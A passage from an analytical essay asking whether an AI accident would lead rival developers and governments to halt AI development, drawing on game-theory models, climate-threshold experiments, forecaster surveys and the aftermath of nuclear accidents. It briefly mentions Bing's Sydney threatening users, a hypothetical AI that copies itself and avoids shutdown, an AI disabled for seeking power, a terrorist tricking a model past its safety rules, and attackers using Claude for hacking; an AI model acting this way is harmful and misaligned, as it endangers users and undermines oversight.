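An accident could easily strengthen such beliefs if competitors blame the company whose system failed rather than the technology. A company that blames its competitor is less frightened for itself, as in the earlier example of four companies, and in Tan's model it may also feel a duty to hurry.

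The premium can also be negative, although Tan does not develop this case. Suppose the player expects its rival to feel less pressure and test for longer if the player holds back, raising the rival's chance of safety to 90%. The player then deploys only above 25 if D is 100, and above 37.5 if D is 200. D affects the threshold again because waiting now reduces the danger that both players face.

Tan rules this out by assuming that one player's waiting does not change the likelihood of catastrophe. But elsewhere in the model, safety improves with research time according to the formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If one player's restraint delays the first deployment by a year, both players benefit from that year of research. Tan's assumption is reasonable when a rival is about to deploy regardless of what anyone else does, but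 much less reasonable when each side is hurrying because of the other.

### The dispute over which game it is

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma. They think the danger is so great that each state would rather have both hold back than win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

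A simple version of this argument, which circulated online in August 2026, shows how much danger it takes. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if it is safe, but loses K if it causes a catastrophe, which has probability q. A joint halt is then stable if

q > W / (W + K).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The condition doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because that matters only if the rival builds. Fear of losing can still make a country race against a rival it distrusts, but it cannot by itself turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

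This model fits the question of a halt better than the RAND model does, because the alternative to racing is to build nothing. But W and K are whatever the people in charge believe them to be. A leader who hopes that AI will cure aging, and expects to die without it, might value winning almost as much as he fears catastrophe.

This version assumes that only the first system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system could also cause one, joining the race would add to the danger, and a sufficiently frightened actor would stop regardless of what its rival did. For example, suppose the payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −10 for a catastrophe, and each system built fails independently with probability q. Holding back against a racing rival is the better choice whenever q is above 10%. At q = 20%, an actor's expected payoff is −2.8 if it holds back and −3.6 if it joins the race.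 This is the best case for the objection, because an actor would stop without needing to trust its rival to do the same. The case fits accidents that any developer could cause alone better than a contest in which the first winner controls everything afterwards.

Other writers think the prisoner's dilemma will last. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts the AI race with overfishing, where the reward for cheating shrinks as the fish run out and everyone can see the damage. AI capability does not run out with use, a lead may grow, the race may have only one round, and rivals cannot easily see each other's failures. But the essay also accepts that the reward for winning depends on controlling the system, and that shared evidence of failures could turn the race into a stag hunt. On this view, an accident could help by making each racer doubt that it would be able to control the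 system it built.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and claims that universal acceleration is the only stable outcome even when all actors recognize the risk of catastrophe. It argues that they see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible future one. An accident might weaken that contrast by making catastrophe seem nearer. The argument also does not account for what rivals do, since an actor whose rivals have all halted is no longer certain to fall behind.

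*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage as a third choice besides racing and restraint. In the paper's first model, the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each worsen the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

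When the danger is small, the race may not be a dilemma. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always choose safe development each have an expected payoff of 59, while two that always choose unsafe development would each have 68 if there were no risk of a setback. Both are therefore better off racing until that risk passes about 13%. The game also differs from Tan's in who bears the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it as a game in which only a company that finishes first, or ties for first, can suffer the setback, and a company that finishes behind keeps what it has earned. The loss from a setback therefore does not cancel out, because a company avoids it by losing the race. An accident that mainly threatens the developer responsible, through lawsuits or lost customers, should deter racing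 even in a contest where a shared catastrophe would not.

### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people cooperate when they all face the same catastrophe. They put 400 students from the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change.

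Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then chose in private how many chips to give.

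Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. For others it was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the number afterwards. The loss was either a known €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one student gave much less than pledged. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference.

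The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students give 15 chips each, the tenth can save €6 by giving nothing, but then everyone, including the tenth, loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05, but the more expensive chips cost €1, so the buyer loses €0.80 on a chip that gives the group €2 in total. The students are in a prisoner's dilemma again, even though they all fear the same catastrophe.

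The students who did not know the threshold also proposed a higher total on average, about 166 chips compared with about 150 in the other groups, but they gave less, contributing fewer than 80. About four in five gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the same economists looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. In theory, that point is a range of 15.8 chips, the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip. Ten groups played each version.

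| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The first and last rows match results from the 2012 experiment so closely that they may come from the same sessions. The middle rows are the new evidence. They show that cooperation collapses as the range widens from 10 to 20 chips, as predicted.

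In these games, as in Tan's model, all the players share the loss from a catastrophe, but here the loss still affects each player's choice because one player's contribution can decide whether the catastrophe happens. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known and the loss is large enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is uncertain, each contribution changes the probability of catastrophe only slightly, and the players' situation becomes more like the one in Tan's model.

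Greater fear could in theory offset uncertainty about the threshold, because people can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty when the loss is larger. A loss of €95 would be enough to support cooperation even when the threshold lies anywhere between 100 and 200, but neither experiment tested losses that large. Some fear is also better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

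The information an AI accident provides may therefore matter more than the fear it causes. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. An accident might show that the danger is real, but developers could still believe that one more model would be safe. An accident that showed which capability or training method was dangerous would give them a definite place to stop.

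The comparison makes the objection look stronger than it is in two ways. Students who gave nothing saved at most €11, while a developer that carries on during a halt might win the market. The students in a group also had the same payoffs and information, yet in two of the 20 groups, one person who broke a pledge was enough to cause the loss for all ten.

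## Whether one accident would alarm every actor

After an AI accident, each company and government, unlike the students in these experiments, would have to decide for itself what had gone wrong and whether its own systems could fail in the same way. The objection depends on nearly all of them reaching the same frightening conclusion.

### The case that a disaster would stop AI research

The LessWrong user lc argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would bring the field close to a shutdown. lc was responding to the view that an AI disaster would not change much, because governments did little to prevent another pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions of people.

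lc thinks the comparison fails because people treat a pandemic as a natural event, which leaves them no industry to punish. A better comparison is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It did not conclusively kill anyone, but on lc's account it led to rules so strict that new American plants stopped making economic sense. Big technology companies are already unpopular, and politicians would compete to condemn the one responsible. lc expects that company to close its AI research at the very least, and Congress to set up a regulator like the one that approves medicines.

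In this version of the objection, the public frightens politicians into stopping the AI companies, so the companies themselves don't have to be alarmed. Even company D, the least worried of the four in the earlier example, would have to stop, provided it was in the same country. lc thought American and British law could have a huge effect if the relevant researchers all lived under it and no other country could easily replace them. Those conditions are harder to assume now that Chinese companies also build strong models.

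One commenter on the post doubts that people would agree that AI was responsible. If a nuclear warhead went off in a city, some experts might blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blamed human hackers, terrorists or bad security. A year later there might be a fairly convincing case that it was an AI, but the public would still be unsure and news coverage would have turned to other topics. Companies might be privately convinced by then, but they would lack the common knowledge of AI's responsibility that would help them halt together.

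Another commenter points out that nuclear regulation left military programs largely alone. Similarly, an AI accident might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories carried on. A third agrees that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thinks small accidents are more likely and might not have that effect. lc also doubts that a large but survivable disaster will happen, because an AI able to cause one could probably kill everyone.

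Regulation might also slow the most careful developers most, since the countries with the strictest rules may already have the most careful developers. If governments stopped companies A and B while C and D kept working elsewhere, A and B would lose market share just as if they had halted voluntarily. One of lc's commenters similarly expects the response to a warning shot to crush the most advanced projects while others start up abroad or in secret, so that advanced AI arrives later but with a lower chance of being safe. The commenter thinks the response would do good overall only if it suppressed AI research worldwide at least as fiercely as governments now resist the spread of nuclear weapons.

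lc answers that moving abroad rarely works for anything more complicated than drug smuggling, because researchers lose their funding and colleagues. This is a fair reason to expect a delay. But it does not help a company that has halted if its strongest competitor was abroad to begin with.

### Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that governments respond badly even to enormous shocks. Its example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make a virus more contagious or deadlier to study it.

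Biosecurity experts had worried about such work for years before the pandemic, and dangerous germs escaped from laboratories fairly regularly. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that the research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. A ban would have done little harm, since few scientists do this work and, in their view, it has produced almost no benefit. But as of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted around the world.

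One argument is that an AI accident is unlikely to lead to a ban on AI, because a pandemic did not lead to a ban that should have been much easier to achieve. Banning AI would probably be harder because AI makes a lot of money and many governments want it.

An earlier episode is more encouraging. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals.

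The US government paused gain-of-function research after accidents that caused no outbreak and did not involve gain-of-function experiments. It could do so easily because it was paying for the work, whereas private investors pay for most AI development. The pause applied only to American funding, so it gave laboratories in other countries no reason to stop. It lasted about three years, which gave officials time to write new rules, but those rules did not bind other countries either.

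The pandemic is a poor test of lc's claim, which concerns a disaster with an obvious culprit. lc argues that American laboratories escaped new restrictions because COVID-19 did not come from them. If that is right, we can learn little from the pandemic's aftermath about what would happen if everyone knew which company's AI had killed people. The aftermath does suggest that a huge death toll is not enough to bring new restrictions when the cause is in dispute.

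The response to the pandemic also divided people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the United States seemed inclined by 2025 to stop paying for gain-of-function research, but that there was little or no coordination between countries. They think the problem may have become harder to solve since the pandemic because it is now more political. An AI accident could divide people in the same way if one party called for a halt and the other opposed the halt for that reason.

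### Why a near miss may not alarm anyone

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objects to waiting for a warning shot because it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people have to infer that something terrible nearly happened or might happen next time. Anyone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot may therefore be promising only to take it seriously once something convinces them.

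Gwern's example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police, and people found this funny because it could do neither. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. We laugh at the child because almost all children grow up to be normal, moral adults, but we can't be sure of the same for AI. Microsoft treated the threats as a bug to patch, and when similar behavior appeared in later models, people were already used to it.

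Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how the same event can leave people with very different levels of fear. It can be written as

odds after the event = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an event is if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose two people both think a threat from a chatbot is five times as likely if AI is dangerous. If one starts with a 1% belief that AI is dangerous and the other with a 20% belief, seeing such a threat raises their beliefs to about 4.8% and 56%. A third person thinks chatbots copy threats from the internet whether or not AI is dangerous, so their ratio is one and their belief stays the same.

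This restates the earlier condition for a halt, d + s + e > T. If d is the log odds, then s is the log of the likelihood ratio that everyone accepts, and e is each actor's departure from s.

Gwern also describes how near misses can make people less careful. Investigators of a plane crash or factory explosion usually find several earlier warnings. Nothing bad followed each warning, so people concluded that the danger was exaggerated and carried on. Safety researchers call this pattern the normalization of deviance. Competition could make it worse, because a company that halted after a near miss would have fallen behind its competitors, and if no disaster followed, its managers might decide not to halt next time.

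The argument is much weaker for an accident that kills thousands of people. Gwern himself says such an event would be a disaster and not a warning shot, and it would be hard to find funny. But people could still disagree about what caused it and whether it could happen again.

### Four lessons from the same accident

If a terrorist used company B's model to design a virus that killed thousands of people, other companies and governments could draw at least four lessons from the attack.

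| Lesson | Company B | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| AI is too dangerous to keep developing | Halts | Halt |
| B was careless | Halts, or its government makes it halt | Carry on, perhaps faster |
| The terrorist was to blame | Restricts access and carries on | Carry on |
| The world needs better AI for defense | Speeds up | Speed up |

An accident removes the competitive penalty for stopping only if actors conclude from it that AI is too dangerous. If everyone blames a terrorist instead, there may be no halt, and the accident has little effect on which companies survive.

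If people blame the accident on one company's carelessness, the effect depends on which company it was. In the earlier example, each company that halts loses 30% of its business. If only D, the company least willing to halt, stops after the accident, its market share falls from 10% to 7.2%, and the share of A, the most willing, rises from 20% to 20.6%. The market then shifts slightly toward companies willing to stop. But if the accident involves A's model and only A halts, A's share falls to 14.9%. Careless companies should have more accidents, but a careful company might be more likely to notice and report its own. Rivals that believe they are safer may also hurry to deploy first, because of what Tan calls the saviour premium.

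A company that halts fares worse if others conclude from the accident that they need AI for defense, because demand for AI then grows while the company is away. If A halts and loses 30% of its business while the other three each grow by 20%, A's share falls to 12.7%. Its government might also accuse it of abandoning the country in an emergency.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies responding to such an attack in this way. The companies might say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for fighting pandemics. Or they might say the terrorist could trick the model into breaking its safety rules only because it was too stupid to see what he wanted, so they need to build a more intelligent one. Something similar but milder happened in 2025. After attackers used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities they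 had exploited were also crucial for defending against such attacks. The argument is reasonable, though limited, and it gives companies a reason to keep building AI.

A company has a financial motive to prefer lessons from an accident that let it continue, and choosing such a lesson is easier when nobody can establish the cause. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA engineers traced it to a probable wiring fault. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with AI companies, which retrain a misbehaving model until the bad behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

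A clear diagnosis could reduce shared alarm. If investigators traced an AI accident to a fault in one company's training method, rivals that used a different method would have a good reason to continue. A diagnosis would lead every company to stop only if the fault lay in something they all do.

However, people can respond to an accident without understanding it correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a fairly minor accident in the same way. The response might then depend less on what the accident showed than on who had a plan ready, and different countries might have different plans.

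### What the accident would have to be like

An accident can stop AI development only if several conditions hold. It has to happen while there is still time to act. People have to feel its effects suddenly, since they get used to harm that builds up slowly. It also has to surprise them, because an event they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds. They have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI caused it, and they have to want less AI as a result. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready.

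A visible AI failure could be a repeat of the Colonial Pipeline attack, this time by an AI agent working for criminals. In 2021, human hackers broke into the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel in the southeastern United States, and drivers lined up to buy gas.

The AI version of the attack would probably pass the tests of likelihood and timing, since hackers often attack infrastructure and already use AI to help them. It would also pass the test of visible harm, because lines at gas stations are hard to ignore. By comparison, a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more impressive, but it cut off electricity for only a few hours, and most people elsewhere soon forgot it. The AI attack would also be sudden, although people might pay less attention if it followed a series of smaller ones.

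A cyberattack by AI would do worse on the other tests. Experts have predicted AI hacking for years, so only an unusually destructive or skillful attack would surprise many people. Investigators might find evidence that an AI carried out most of the attack, but the public could still blame the criminals, or a foreign government that sheltered them. People would naturally demand better computer security, probably with more AI. Officials' existing policy proposals would probably also concern security, since few governments have a plan for halting AI development.

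The accident's timing, suddenness and visible harm are similar for everyone and contribute to the common shock, but observers differ in how surprised they are, whom they blame and what response they want. A government that had sponsored an AI attack, for example, would not be surprised by it. It might learn mainly that AI makes a useful weapon, and be encouraged by the same event that frightened its rival.

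If a government has a 60% chance of being surprised, a 60% chance of blaming AI and a 60% chance of wanting less of it, and these are independent, the chance of all three is about 22%. The chance that all three happen in two governments that react independently is about 5%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is too pessimistic, because an attack that killed many people would make each reaction more likely in both countries. But the example shows why an accident that seems likely to alarm one country may be much less likely to alarm two.

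### What forecasters said would change their minds

In 2023 the American Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 AI skeptics and 11 experts who were already concerned about AI how much particular events would change their views. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

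The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating each other. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse humanity would not recover from. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants also estimated what the risk would be if certain events happened by 2030. The table shows each group's median estimate, first if the event does not happen and then if it does. The researchers calculated the first estimate from participants' other answers.

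| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.10% → 0.25% | 22% → 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (about ten minutes' thought) | 0.10% → 0.32% | 23% → 37% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (about an hour's thought) | 0.10% → 1.3% | 23% → 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 0.10% → 1.0% | 23% → 25% |
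| A developer disables an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 0.12% → 0.20% | 18% → 30% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 0.10% → 0.09% | 22% → 9% |

In the ten-minute version of the question about two disasters, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and the second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or cause $10 billion of damage. Even after two disasters, the median skeptic would be much less worried than the median concerned participant was before any.

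Still, after an hour's thought, the skeptics said that two disasters would make them 13 times as worried. In terms of Bayes' rule, that is a large update from very low starting odds. They also put the chance of two such disasters at only about 0.25%, so they were describing how they would react to events they thought very unlikely.

The concerned participants' forecasts are harder to interpret. They said two disasters would make a catastrophe more likely when they had ten minutes to think, but less likely when they had an hour. Their individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response that made AI safer. A person frightened enough to demand an immediate halt could forecast a lower risk because they expected the halt to happen. The forecasts therefore reflect both fear and expectations about what other people would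 do.

A low forecast also does not show that someone would refuse to halt. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Under the earlier condition for a stable joint halt, q > W/(W + K), an actor that put the risk at 0.1% would halt only if it thought a catastrophe was more than 999 times as bad as winning was good. At 1.3%, the threshold falls to about 76 times. Two disasters might be enough for a skeptic who thought extinction was hundreds of times worse than losing a market. However, a forecast of all AI risk up to 2100 is only a rough substitute for the risk of building one system.

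The questions were hypothetical, the group was small, and people may be bad at predicting their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence of this. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but six of them lowered their estimates over the eight weeks, and three of those six attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. The participants also had no AI company to protect. An executive with billions of dollars at stake might be slower to become alarmed, or might be alarmed but halt only if rivals did.

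*Why They Disagree* (2025) also gives some support to the finding that the two sides disagree mainly about how the world works. It analyzed arguments that prominent supporters and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It concluded that their disputes came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and less from different moral values. This mildly supports the objection, because an accident can provide evidence about cause and effect but is unlikely to change what people value. However, people also use their existing beliefs about cause and effect to interpret the accident.

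In the forecasting study, the most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. The median skeptic would put the risk at 1% if superforecasters came to put it at 5% or more, and at 0.02% if they did not. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of new evidence and were not simply following their peers. If companies behave the same way, a skeptical company might pay little attention when a company known for its caution halts after an accident, and much more when another skeptical company does.

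## What nuclear accidents did to operators and national programmes

The forecasters were reacting to imaginary disasters, but nuclear power has had three real ones that the whole world heard about: a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, an explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and several meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. If the objection is right, each should have made everyone stop, at least for a while. The effects on operators, the companies that run reactors, differed from the effects on states, which decide whether anyone may build them.

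### Three Mile Island and the American operators

On March 28, 1979, a water pump failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island. A valve opened correctly to relieve the pressure but then stuck open. Nothing on the control panel showed this, so the operators did not realize that cooling water was escaping, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 km received about 0.08 millisieverts, compared with about 2 millisieverts from natural sources in an average year in Europe.

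The same kind of valve had failed 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers asked for a warning to all similar plants, but their request got lost in the bureaucracy.

By the end of 1979, American operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) says that every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, and that INPO has 22 members.

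INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes a system in which INPO and the operators agree on standards that often go beyond the regulator's. A team that includes staff from other operators then visits each plant, writes a confidential report and gives the plant an overall numerical rating. Operators lent INPO more than 600 people for such short assignments in 2006. Members also have to tell each other about equipment failures and near misses, the step missing before Three Mile Island.

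Much of the pressure to improve comes from other chief executives. They meet several times a year, and they must attend the meeting where they discuss INPO's evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large power company told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but was less sure about two of his coal plants.

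If a member ignores INPO's inspectors, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member. INPO also lets the operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, read its reports on the plants it insures, and a suspended operator would have trouble getting insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

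Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against every operator. Operators also had a direct financial stake in each other's safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share any costs of an accident beyond what the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it was what moved the industry to act.

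An example shows why the operators wanted inspections rather than just resolving to be careful. Suppose there are 27 operators, and an accident at any one costs each of them 100 units. A safety measure that lowers one operator's accident risk by one percentage point is worth 1 unit to that operator and 26 to the others combined. If the measure costs 5 units, no operator will pay for it alone. But if all 27 have to adopt it, each pays 5 and gains about 27. Fear of a shared loss therefore gives each operator a strong reason to want the others inspected, though that operator has to accept inspection in return.

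INPO's results look impressive, although the figures are its own. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. The regulator had also tightened its rules after 1979, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. Nor did it prevent every near miss. In 2002 inspectors found serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, and INPO attributed the damage partly to a poor safety culture there.

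INPO made reactors safer to run, but it was never meant to stop them. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed off until 1985 and then ran until September 2019, according to Physics Today. The other operators could improve safety without giving up their business, so they never really faced the penalty for stopping. They probably earned more by improving safety, because a plant running at 91% of its capacity produces 44% more electricity than one running at 63%.

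### The decline in American orders

American companies started no new reactors for about 30 years, and they canceled nearly 100 orders after the Three Mile Island accident. This is the halt that lc and others have in mind when they cite the accident, but it is hard to say how much of it the accident caused.

The US nuclear industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of the reactors canceled in the United States between 1960 and 2010 were canceled before the accident. The oil crisis of 1973–74 had raised inflation and interest rates, which especially hurt plants that cost a lot to build and little to run. Demand for large power plants, which had grown by 6–7% a year in the 1960s, was falling.

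Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident itself turned the public against nuclear power and stopped the American fleet from growing. Csereklyei also finds a large negative effect in the United States, lasting until her data end in 2009, and no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction. But her model treats the whole period after 1979 as affected by the accident, so its estimate would also include the effects of anything else that kept Americans from building in those years. Her data also leave out almost all the plants that companies abandoned half-built after 1979. Plants begun just before the accident were the least finished and probably the most likely to be abandoned, so leaving them out could make the decline seem to start earlier than it did.

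Most plausibly, the accident made an existing slump permanent. If so, it is weaker evidence of how fear would affect AI companies, because a company doesn't need much of a scare to cancel a project it already doubts will pay for itself. AI companies' products are in high demand, and their investors are eager.

Companies also finished many of the plants they had already begun. The number of reactors operating in the United States kept rising after Three Mile Island and reached 90 by 1985. Companies cancelled planned reactors much more readily than they closed existing ones.

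### Chernobyl and the international rules

The Chernobyl explosion on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later.

The Soviet government had hidden earlier accidents. According to Csereklyei, one at Chernobyl in 1982 would probably have received the same official severity rating as Three Mile Island. An explosion at a military waste site in 1957 ranks one level higher. Neither could cause shared alarm, because hardly anyone knew about them.

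Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, governments agreed on two treaties. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other commits states to help each other in an emergency. Governments could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, with experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted and staff who knew how to draft treaties.

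Neither treaty required anyone to close a reactor or stop building one. Under a later treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their safety measures and review each other's reports. In 2015, four years after Fukushima, its members issued a declaration on preventing accidents that, according to the NRC, "does not establish new requirements".

Operators went further and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to share lessons from accidents, as an INPO executive recalls in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). WANO copied INPO's peer reviews and included Soviet operators. Chernobyl had shown the need for it, since Soviet engineers had known about a dangerous flaw in the reactor's control rods since 1983. A similar accident had reportedly happened near Leningrad in 1975, but nobody told the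 other plants.

However, no worldwide regulator backed WANO and no single insurer covered all its members, so the alarm spread INPO's methods more widely than the means of enforcing them.

Governments responded very differently to Chernobyl. Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. Finland gave up plans for a new reactor, but began building one in 2005. Swedish voters had already chosen in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but after Chernobyl the government resisted heavy public pressure to go faster. Sweden missed the 2010 deadline and still has nuclear plants.

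Ukraine kept its reactors running, including the undamaged ones at Chernobyl, the last of which closed in 2000. Nuclear power has since supplied more than half the country's electricity. The Kennan Institute notes the apparent paradox that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it. Dependence on nuclear power may explain some of this. Like the state in the earlier example that used AI to run its grid, Ukraine could be thoroughly alarmed and still find shutdown too expensive. Soviet and later Russian engineers modified the other reactors of the Chernobyl type, giving them faster shutdown systems and more neutron-absorbing material. Eleven of these reactors were still running in 2013.

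### Two attempts to measure the effect

Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. For each country and year, she added up the capacity of the reactors that began construction. She estimated how this total depended on the previous year's construction, the country's energy use, and whether the year fell in a period affected by Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or a smaller accident at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Nobody knows how long such a period lasts, so for each country she tried 30,504 combinations of lengths and kept the one that fitted best. She then combined the countries to estimate each accident's worldwide effect.

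Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on new construction worldwide, but Chernobyl had a clear negative one, with a coefficient of −0.82 on the logarithm of construction. Csereklyei takes this to mean that there would have been 82% more construction without the accident. But if the logarithms are natural, as is usual in economics, Chernobyl reduced construction by about 56%, and there would have been more than twice as much without it. The reduction is about 42% when Csereklyei also allows for a general downward trend.

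These percentages are rough. Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure because zero has no logarithm. As a result, a drop from one large reactor to none counts as a thousandfold fall. Choosing the best-fitting periods also makes the effects look more certain than they are. Csereklyei acknowledges that some of the results are absurd. According to one, the little-known Swiss accident held back construction in China until 2004.

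The differences between countries matter more to the objection than the average does. Chernobyl's negative effect lasted until the end of the data in Germany, Belgium, Canada and several other countries. It ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, and Japan showed no negative effect. Even an accident as frightening as Chernobyl did not slow every country, and the slowdowns varied in length.

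Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, use several versions of a calculation to compare how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant.

| | Countries | Change in reactors added per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 34 | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer |
| Democracies in 1985 | 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 fewer |
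| Other countries | 19 | no change to 0.3 fewer |

Democracies, where the slowdown was largest, had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The paper, which is preliminary, suggests that competitors helped turn public fear into policy. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and the recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. AI has no obvious competitor like the coal industry, which was rich and well organized and would have profited if everyone had stopped using nuclear power.

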